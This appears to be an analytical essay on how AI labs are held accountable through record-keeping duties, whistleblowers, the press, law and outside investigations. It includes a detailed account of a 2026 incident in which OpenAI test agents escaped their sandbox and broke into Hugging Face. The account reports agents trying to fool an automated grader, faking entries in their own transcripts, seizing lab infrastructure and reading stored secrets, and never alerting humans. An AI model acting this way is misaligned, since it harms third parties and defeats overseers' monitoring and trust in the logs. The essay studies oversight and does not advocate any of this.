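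A badly designed duty to warn could have a similar effect. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* that OpenAI argues it shouldn't have to meet the standard for psychotherapists, who must warn the authorities about a patient's credible threats. If a court imposed that duty only on companies whose staff had read a threatening conversation, a lab could avoid it by having staff read fewer conversations. The duty would have to cover threats that a reasonably careful company would have noticed.

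Judges can punish a lab for shredding a document but usually can't punish it for never writing one, so legislation has to require labs to keep records. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* identifies a gap of this kind in California's SB 53, under which a lab can make its regular risk summaries less revealing by assessing less. The institute recommends that labs be required to report regularly on each category of catastrophic risk, have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, and preserve the evidence of any incident for five years. In the example above, if a missing review also cost the lab $2 billion after an accident, the lab's expected cost without the review would rise to $40 million, and it could justify spending up to $20 million on the review.

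## The press and insiders who speak

A lab that avoids writing down a danger still employs people who know about it. One of them can tell a reporter, who checks the story and publishes it, and a legislator or prosecutor may then use legal powers to investigate. The three need one another because the insider has the facts but usually can't make the lab change, the reporter can't compel anybody to answer, and the official may not know there is anything to ask about.

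In early 2023 a hacker got into a forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work. In April, managers told the staff and the board, according to Portfolio's *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára* (2024). They didn't tell the public because the attack hadn't touched customers' or partners' data. They didn't tell the FBI because they didn't think a foreign government was involved. The public learned of the break-in about 15 months later, after people who knew about it talked to the press. California's SB 53 probably wouldn't require a lab to report such a break-in, since its definition of an incident covers the theft of model weights but not of conversations.

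### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked people leaving the company to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The agreement also barred signers from revealing that it existed, so outsiders could easily have thought they were silent because they had no complaints.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left that April. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* quotes him as saying he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI (artificial general intelligence). *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk.

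In mid-May the journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreements in Vox. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. Piper then obtained company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity. The documents made it much harder to blame an overlooked clause in the exit papers, though Altman's signature doesn't prove that he had read every page.

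Within days OpenAI dropped the threat to vested equity, took the promise out of its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it. No official had ordered these changes. The story suited the press unusually well because the evidence was a document any reader could understand and the company could easily fix the problem.

Confidentiality agreements were still in place in June 2024, when 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that the agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns internally and with the public without fear of retaliation, according to The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024). Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help to them because those laws mostly protect people who report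 illegal activity, and a lab can take serious risks without breaking the law.

### What an insider and a reporter risk

A true statement can still breach a confidentiality agreement. An insider who loses their job also loses any unvested shares. An engineer due to receive $4 million of shares in equal yearly amounts over four years would lose $3 million if dismissed after the first year. In the San Francisco area, both members of a couple often work in AI, so one person's disclosure may put two careers at risk.

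American law protects reporters much better than their sources. A reporter can generally publish accurate information of public importance even if the source broke the rules to supply it, as long as the reporter did nothing illegal to get it. A prominent company that sues for defamation normally has to show that the story was false and that the publisher knew this or recklessly ignored the truth. English law, which matters for Google DeepMind in London, is tougher on publishers because a publisher that relies on truth as its defence has to prove the story is true. Even a publisher with a strong defence may drop a story if it can't afford the legal fees.

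Critics outside the labs have complained of pressure too. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Nathan Calvin's group, Encode, accused OpenAI of intimidation after OpenAI subpoenaed it during the company's legal fight with Musk. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. That was a fair question, but a subpoena is a heavy burden for an organisation with three staff.

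### How reporters confirm a secret

A reporter who hears about a hidden test can't rerun it, so reporters usually look for a second source or a document and then ask the company, which has strong reasons not to help. In a letter to Altman, the Democratic lawmakers Warren and Trahan say that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in its search engine in India in 2022, before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. Microsoft at first denied this, and changed its answer only after a former OpenAI employee spoke out.

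Technical claims are even harder for outsiders to check. On 1 September 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused". Few readers outside the company could judge how much of it was wrong. OpenAI then started looking for the source of the leak, which suggests that at least some of the report was right.

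Reporters also want interviews and early access to products, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with a lab. Their employers may have money at stake too. Vox's owner agreed to license its articles to OpenAI less than two weeks after Piper's first story, and the owner of The Wall Street Journal signed a similar deal that month. The New York Times, by contrast, is suing OpenAI. All three outlets have published damaging stories about the company, so these interests haven't determined the coverage, but readers should know about them.

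### The dismissals of October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. In 2025, before joining, Korbak and Balesni led a widely read paper arguing that AI companies should keep their models' chains of thought readable. By the summer of 2026 they feared that new designs would let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

Balesni wrote a proposal that companies avoid such designs and discussed it with an OpenAI board member and a senior executive. He says he also shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt. As OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, Korbak was also dealing with Greenblatt.

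After The Information's story, OpenAI's security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The investigators found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to 1 October.

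The researchers say OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outsiders. Korbak says the company told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express (2026) reproduces. He believes the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor AI agents. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

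OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. According to Financial Express, Wang says OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and she had asked the IT department to remove it. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

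OpenAI says that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described in public. It denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI also claims the three violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. She also said that the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself, so it is unclear what the company objected to.

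OpenAI has not publicly identified the information it says they mishandled. Nobody has publicly established who leaked the story about Astra, and Greenblatt denies that he did. The disappearing messages don't show who leaked it, because anyone who takes security seriously would want them, not just a leaker. Korbak calls them a basic precaution in Silicon Valley.

Employers often have good reasons not to discuss individual staff in public, but OpenAI may also have learned from an earlier case that giving details can hurt it. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had warned about weak security. The company told him which action it was firing him for, and he later said publicly that it was sharing a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. thezvi observes that this detail made OpenAI look worse. OpenAI denies that it fired Aschenbrenner because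 of his warnings.

The researchers and OpenAI could both be partly right. In their open letter, the three describe an unprecedented investigation, during which OpenAI was still working out its internal policies. Korbak or Balesni could have broken a rule while believing that the contact was part of the job. If any of the three sued, discovery might reveal the security team's findings and whether managers had discussed the researchers' safety advocacy.

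Their former colleagues can't see the evidence either, so the dismissals may frighten them even if OpenAI was justified. In the earlier example, twenty employees knew about a bad test result, and there was a 64 per cent chance that at least one would speak out. If fear cuts each person's chance of speaking out from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the chance that at least one does so falls to 18 per cent.

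Korbak says staff have told him and his colleagues that they are now afraid to talk to third parties. Wang worries that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. The November agreement with Apollo sets some rules. Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with authorised employees, and there must be a record of formal conversations, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Employees now have less reason to fear breaking a rule by accident, but someone who wants to describe a skipped test may not want the conversation on record.

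### Whom the law protects

Two California laws help protect lab employees who report wrongdoing. The state's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency, to a manager or colleague with authority to deal with it, or to a public body holding an inquiry. SB 53 gave labs new legal duties, so staff have more breaches to report. For example, an employee can tell the state attorney general that a large lab has published a misleading statement about its safety framework.

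SB 53 also protects warnings about dangers that break no law, but only if they come from "covered employees", whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that the term probably includes most people whose work relates to AI safety, though a court may have to decide. The danger must also meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, and LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not be enough.

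| Who hears the warning | California: a breach of the law | California: a catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager who can deal with the problem | Protects any employee | Protects covered employees | Protects employees and contractors |
| The state attorney general | Protects any employee | Protects covered employees | Probably protects both |
| A member of Congress | Unclear outside a formal inquiry | Unclear | Protects both |
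| A private evaluator, such as METR | No explicit protection | No explicit protection | No explicit protection |
| A journalist | No explicit protection | No explicit protection | No explicit protection |

The statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, gives an advantage to a covered employee who sues. The employee has to show that a protected disclosure probably contributed to the dismissal. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can act before the trial and, when deciding whether to, must consider the chilling effect on other staff. The threat of a lawsuit matters far more than the state's own penalty, which is at most $10,000 per violation, or half of one per cent of what Kokotajlo stood to lose.

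If OpenAI fired Korbak for talking to METR, as he says the company told him, SB 53 may not help him, because METR isn't on the law's list of protected recipients. He would have a better claim if he could show that a warning to his own managers contributed to his firing. Even then, a court would have to agree that he had described a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, and a gradual loss of readable reasoning might not qualify.

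American courts have strictly read similar lists of who may receive a protected report. Boeing fired two auditors who had told a Seattle newspaper about weaknesses in the company's internal controls, and in 2011 a federal appeals court ruled against them. The financial whistleblower law they relied on protected reports to managers, federal agencies and Congress, and the court refused to extend that protection to reports to the press.

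Large labs also have to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and share the reports with directors at least quarterly. Such a channel could have helped in early 2024. Transformer relays a Washington Post report that OpenAI's investigation into Altman, after the board fired and rehired him, gave employees no confidential way to share information. But LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly stop a lab from trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* also exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests, so reporters can't use those requests to get them from the state.

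The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would fill several of these gaps. It would cover contractors and former staff, and protect warnings about a lab's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger", even if the lab had broken no law. A worker who won a claim could get their job back with double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the bill in May 2025. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* shows no action by June 2026 beyond the bill's referral to a committee, and the bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

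The bill protects contractors from retaliation by a company that pays them for their work. METR accepts no fee for its evaluations, which makes it more independent but also means its staff would probably have no protection if a lab retaliated against them.

The European Union's whistleblower rules go further. They now cover breaches of the AI Act, and they protect contractors as well as employees. They can also protect someone who goes public, for instance if the authorities fail to act on a report in time or there is an imminent danger to the public.

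An evaluator with little legal protection can still complain in public. In early December Alex Meinke, head of research at Apollo, wrote that OpenAI was not giving its evaluators the access it had promised. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither named a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders couldn't tell who was right.

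### From a news story to an official inquiry

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document, more than 200 pages long, that set rules for the company's chatbots. The rules allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. The next day Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired a Judiciary subcommittee, opened an investigation and demanded earlier drafts of the document. In September the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, ordered Meta, OpenAI and five other companies to explain how they protected children from harm by chatbots. Other reports of harm to teenagers had appeared by then, so the order can't be attributed to the Reuters report alone.

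The exit agreements led to a slower response. After The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that staff thought OpenAI had rushed safety tests, five senators wrote to the company. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* reports that they also asked about employee agreements, after news of an anonymous complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission. In the letter, published by Senator Brian Schatz's office, they asked whether OpenAI itself followed the strict policies against retaliation that it required of its suppliers. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman separately about the company's nondisclosure agreements. The following year he introduced the federal whistleblower bill, and his office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* cites such agreements as a reason for it.

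Within hours of The Wall Street Journal reporting the three dismissals on 1 October 2026, Representative Greg Casar promised to demand answers, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. The resulting letter, sent on 29 October, asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. It gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer, Constantin reports. But Casar was in the minority party, unlike Hawley, who chaired a subcommittee when he wrote to Meta.

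Publicity sometimes changes what a lab does without any official stepping in. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that labs respond to it because many of their staff want to do the right thing and managers fear losing them. He also thinks events may move too fast for legislation. One of his examples is Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked while the company was still circulating it. The leak let outsiders criticise details such as a rule that an order stopping a model would expire after 45 days. This kind of pressure is probably strongest when a lab's own employees agree with the critics. It will do less about a risk that most employees have decided to accept.

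### Selective leaks and real secrets

Insiders choose what to leak, and readers cannot easily judge the motives of an anonymous source, who may have lost an argument at work, dislike a manager or hold shares in a competitor. An insider may also know only part of the story. For example, an engineer who sees a failed safety test may not know that another team fixed the problem the following week.

News editors prefer stories about people and conflict. To them, the firing of three researchers is a better story than a survey with badly worded questions, although METR thought such a survey mattered to Anthropic's case that its models were safe. A risk that grows a little with each model may never become news. The Information's report on Astra shows that reporters sometimes cover such risks, but also how easily a company can dismiss a technical story that few readers can check.

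Labs have good reasons to fear leaks. A description of a new model design could save a competitor months of work, and chat logs may contain customers' medical or financial details. On 13 October the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, whom it accused of hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room. UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years* reports that staff had told management before the end of 2022 that too many people could see details of projects they didn't work on. OpenAI says that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate, tightly controlled stores. Outsiders know about the staff warnings only because five people told reporters, so preventing every leak would also have kept those warnings from the public.

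An insider with an alarming document could avoid exposing trade secrets by taking it to an official who can read it in confidence. California offers this route through its attorney general. But LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act if the lab hasn't broken a law, and that the office still needs access to people who can evaluate such a report. An employee who expects the state to do nothing may well call a reporter instead.

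## The 2026 Hugging Face incident: what outsiders could learn

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on the test. After Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI took four days to realise that the agents were its own.

Outsiders eventually learned a great deal about what the agents did. They learned much less about how OpenAI had handled the warning signs.

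### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI's technical report, which the company published on 26 August, supplies most of the dates.

| Date in 2026 | Inside OpenAI | Outside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | No sign that anyone knew |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to the hacking test and the message board, and advise that the test can continue | No sign that anyone knew |
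| 5–7 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of a software server. They rebuild it and restart the tests | JFrog, which makes the server software, hears about a flaw in it |
| 11–13 July | Nobody realises that the agents are attacking another company | Hugging Face finds the intruders and cuts them off |
| 16–17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is safe | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
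| 19–20 July | A new alert leads staff to their own agents | Hugging Face learns that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its first public statement | The public learns whose agents they were |
| 27 July | OpenAI is still investigating | Hugging Face publishes a technical timeline |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | Outside investigators publish theirs |

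OpenAI's staff saw the first signs about eight weeks before the company said anything publicly. Two weeks before the break-in, they knew that agents in this test were misusing a message board. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It also says that in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realize how significant the message board was.

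The report doesn't identify the team that noticed in May or say whom it told. Metz and Stone wrote in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI knew in late May, but the report establishes only that one team knew. House Democrats later asked for more information by letter but learned little.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, though Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts this a day earlier. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's platform. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. It might eventually have traced the attack through that name, but comparing records with OpenAI confirmed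 the source in a day.

### What the victim could see

Hugging Face had detailed records of what the intruders did on its systems. Its replay of the attack, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The company recovered them from the agent's own logs on a code sandbox, an online space for running programs, according to a passage from its timeline quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The agents had left much of the evidence outside OpenAI, where Hugging Face could access it.

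But the records didn't show who was behind the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) suggested that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an openly available model with none. Both guesses were wrong. The attack came from a lab's own test, and most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had never released. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) could still report only that an AI agent framework was responsible.

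Hugging Face also described the intruder as a single autonomous agent system. Only OpenAI's records showed that about 700 agents had worked together.

Hugging Face's evidence, as the victim, was most useful on the damage and the dates. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces a finding that the intruders reached only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests. Outsiders could also check OpenAI's account against Hugging Face's own date for the end of the attack, 13 July.

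### The terms of the outside investigation

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research describe six days they spent at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment, though OpenAI let them use one of its models for free.

OpenAI set the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July. Almost everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later, though they also saw one transcript from 26 June, when an agent first gained administrator access to the server. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that they could look at only a single week, which is roughly what they read but shorter than the agreed period.

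The agreement listed seven questions, six of them about the agents: which models they ran on, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the incident. That question suits the company because it encourages readers to blame the test. It was also a good question, since many of the tasks turned out to be impossible and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

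The investigators could not examine:

- what the agents had done during training since May
- how agents took over parts of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July
- whether the agents had used the message board to attack anyone else
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how it had investigated the incident, or whether its planned fixes were adequate
- how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

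METR had just called for a broader inquiry in which outside experts could run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

The investigators could not run the model used by about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack, which OpenAI calls its highly persistent internal model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Locking up a dangerous model is sensible, but it prevented some obvious experiments, such as giving the model a solvable task or taking away the message board to see whether it still attacked anyone.

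OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, whereas METR's later terms at Anthropic allow only narrow redactions. The investigators state at the top of their report that, except where they note otherwise, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". Readers can therefore be fairly sure that no important finding was removed without being disclosed. OpenAI removed details of how it had trained the internal model and limited the investigators to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Their private report contained more than 100, so they paraphrased some of the others.

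The investigators admit they knew their report might discourage other labs from inviting outsiders in. They say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

### Finding out what was missing

An investigator who depends on a lab for records needs a way to tell whether the lab has left anything out. On their first visit, the investigators began with about 80 transcripts, the step-by-step records of what individual agents did and thought. OpenAI then added about 200 more. It had chosen these by searching for signs of the intrusion, so nobody knew how much the search had missed.

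Late on the last day of that visit, OpenAI handed over the full contents of the main message board, which let the investigators test whether the transcripts were complete. Agents had written all the messages, so a complete set of transcripts should show each one being written. On their second visit, they picked 100 messages at random. Fifteen were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

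It then invited the investigators back for a third visit, on 15 and 16 August, and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts from a simple search for any agent that had used the board. The investigators already had some of these. This time they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had produced them, and six more to a likely author. They concluded that they now had a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board from 7 to 13 July.

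The fuller records changed the findings. The investigators did not learn until their third visit that some agents had successfully faked entries in their own transcripts. They found these fakes, all small tests, in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. If OpenAI had kept to its original plan of a single two-day visit, the public report would not have included this finding.

OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the investigators back, though it had been slower to agree to a fuller dataset. The investigators proposed one on 3 August but said they were willing to continue without it. OpenAI chose to continue, saying the data would take too long to assemble.

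Some evidence may be impossible to recover. OpenAI told the investigators that replacing the server on 6 July had erased the messages on the earlier board. But OpenAI wrote in its own report that it had preserved the old server's storage, so the messages may still exist. The investigators saw none of them. OpenAI copied the later board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control of the server to alter the board. The investigators think significant tampering is unlikely but can't rule it out.

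### Why an OpenAI model read the records

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Even if the average was only one million, three people reading for eight hours a day would need more than seven years to finish them. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the work.

They had little choice but to use one of OpenAI's models. The Indian Express reports that they could study the logs only at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI would presumably not have wanted its models' private reasoning to pass through a competitor's system. OpenAI also switched off the filters that at first interfered with analysing hacking material. Commercial models' safety filters had also blocked Hugging Face's attack logs, because the filters couldn't tell a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face had nobody to switch them off, so it used GLM-5.2,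 a model that anyone can download and run.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and about 5 per cent of the attacking agents ran on it. The investigators warn that it made mistakes they didn't notice for some time, including leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. It also tended to accept the attacking agents' point of view, and Wijk told reporters the main problem was that it was "very credulous". When one agent described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code in innocent-sounding terms, Sol's write-up didn't make clear that the description was deceptive.

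The investigators didn't notice Sol lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had. They thought reading about agents working together might have made Sol more likely to side with those agents.

Some of their findings depend more on Sol's judgement than others do. If Sol identifies the action that produced a message, a person can check this against the transcript. A claim about why hundreds of agents joined an attack is much harder to check. A second analysis using an unrelated model, perhaps the one Hugging Face used, would have helped show how far Sol had slanted the results. OpenAI could have run this analysis on its own computers to keep the records private.

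### Where the accounts differ

The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before both reports came out on 26 August, and confirming its claims was outside their scope. OpenAI's report covers a longer period in less detail. It is the main source for the warnings in May and June, and it describes how agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI also disclosed that the internal model had increasingly probed its surroundings during training, and that the training process had sometimes rewarded this.

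These are damaging admissions, and outsiders could hardly have discovered them. The report also includes claims that favor OpenAI, such as that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. An outsider would need both the monitoring system and the original records to test this.

OpenAI's report describes the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test, but the investigators think the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automated grader worked so they could fool it. This difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better won't stop an agent that is trying to deceive the grader. In a sample of 100 agents, about 60 per cent seemed mainly interested in the grader and 30 per cent in solutions or other agents' records. But Sol classified them, and the investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully.

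OpenAI and the investigators also seem to disagree about the faked records. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate records of the agents' actions, but that none of them affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The investigators found fakes in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different log from those transcripts, or if OpenAI overlooked some of the fakes. It would be useful to know which explanation is right, because OpenAI's plan to prevent another incident relies heavily on automated monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions.

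Reporters had no logs, but people told them things that the reports leave out. Buck Shlegeris, head of Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that the investigation had covered "arguably not even the most important parts" of the incident. He considered the agents' takeover of OpenAI's infrastructure more important for judging how serious the incident was. Metz and Stone also prominently featured the May warning, which OpenAI had covered in a single sentence in the main text of its report.

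### What the inquiry achieved

OpenAI said that the collaboration set an important precedent, and the investigators called it an excellent one. Without the investigators, the public would know what the agents did to Hugging Face but would have only OpenAI's explanation of why. The investigators reported findings that a company might have preferred not to publicise. For instance, many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but only between three and six considered alerting a human, and none did.

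In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) credit OpenAI for letting outsiders in, but object that a company with a great deal at stake chose the investigators, decided what they saw and will decide what to do about their findings.

Both views are reasonable, each for a different part of the evidence. The account of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July is quite strong, because the investigators tested whether their records were complete and the end date matches Hugging Face's. But the public still depends almost entirely on OpenAI for an account of the company's own conduct, which the agreement excluded from the investigation.

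OpenAI may have had an innocent reason for this, since three investigators could barely cover one week's events in six days. But they would have needed only an hour or two to interview the staff who advised on 27 June that the test could continue. That interview might be harder now that OpenAI has dismissed the investigators' main technical contact.

### How an air-accident inquiry differs

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, takes charge of the wreckage and flight recorders. The airline must preserve them and any relevant records until the board takes over. The board can enter premises, inspect records and issue subpoenas, and it decides which dates and questions its investigation covers.

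Airlines and manufacturers help the US National Transportation Safety Board investigate accidents because they know the aircraft best, but they work under the board's rules. In 2024, Boeing gave reporters unpublished details of the board's inquiry into how a panel had blown off a 737 MAX in flight, and the board cut off Boeing's access to investigative information. In the OpenAI investigation, by contrast, the company being investigated decided what the investigators could publish.

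A similar agency for AI could have ordered OpenAI in July to preserve everything, including the storage from the old server. It could have run the internal model in a secure facility and followed the evidence back to May and forward to the events of 19 July. Trade secrets would be a weak excuse for refusing. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Indian Express that nuclear and aircraft companies also care about their intellectual property, yet outsiders still get access to their systems.

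A criminal investigation could also obtain OpenAI's records. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement in July, and Schneier on Security asked in August why OpenAI wasn't facing charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That law mainly targets people who intend to break into a computer, and nothing published so far suggests that anyone at OpenAI intended to. Prosecutors would also be looking for a crime, and carelessly deciding to continue a test may not be a crime.

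Legal control of the evidence doesn't help if the evidence was never created or has been erased. Boeing couldn't produce any record of the panel's removal at the factory, and it had overwritten the security video. Air-accident inquiries often take a year or more, by which time a lab may have released several new models. But the board usually publishes its preliminary facts within about a month, which is roughly how long METR and Redwood took. The board can't order an airline or manufacturer to fix what it finds, but it can send its recommendations to a regulator that can.

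## Why separate checks fail together

An AI lab may answer to an auditor, a government tester, a legislative committee, a court and a newspaper. People who accept that each overseer has gaps often hope that another will catch what one misses. Whether that happens depends on how good the overseers are, but even more on whether they tend to miss the same things.

### The arithmetic

Suppose five overseers each miss 30 per cent of the serious problems at a lab. If their misses are unrelated, the chance that all five miss a given problem is 0.3⁵, or 0.24 per cent, which is about one in 400.

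Now suppose that for 20 per cent of problems, the lab withholds the one fact that all five overseers need, so they all miss those problems. If each still misses 30 per cent overall, it must miss 12.5 per cent of the rest, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. Each overseer's miss rate is unchanged, but all five together now miss about 20 per cent of problems, about 80 times as many as they would if their misses were independent. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once because they depend on the same thing.

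| Checks on the lab | Problems that all of them miss |
|---|---|
| Five unrelated checks, each missing 30% | 0.24% |
| Five checks that all need a fact the lab withholds in 20% of cases | 20% |
| The same five, each making half as many other mistakes | 20% |
| The same five, plus a sixth that also relies on the lab | 20% |
| The same five, plus a sixth with its own source that misses half of all problems | 10% |

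A mediocre overseer with its own source of information is worth far more here than another excellent one that relies on the lab.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how often labs withhold something important. But even if the lab withholds the vital fact in only 1 per cent of cases, all five overseers miss about 1.2 per cent of problems, still five times the figure for unrelated checks.

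The overseers' records would not reveal the danger, because they would include only problems that somebody caught and leave out the 20 per cent that all five miss. Each overseer has missed only about 12.5 per cent of the problems that come to light. Someone who multiplied the five rates together would conclude that all five miss one problem in 33,000, when they actually miss one in five.

### Programmers who made the same mistakes

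Overseers can also miss the same problem because it is hard to spot, even when nobody is hiding anything. The best-known evidence comes from software. Some safety-critical systems run several versions of a program, each written by a separate team, and accept the majority's answer. This works well if the teams make different mistakes.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Once a program had passed 200 trial cases, the researchers ran it on a million random ones.

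Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, whereas unrelated failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. Three or more failed together in 704 cases, when the expected number was less than one, and eight failed together in two cases.

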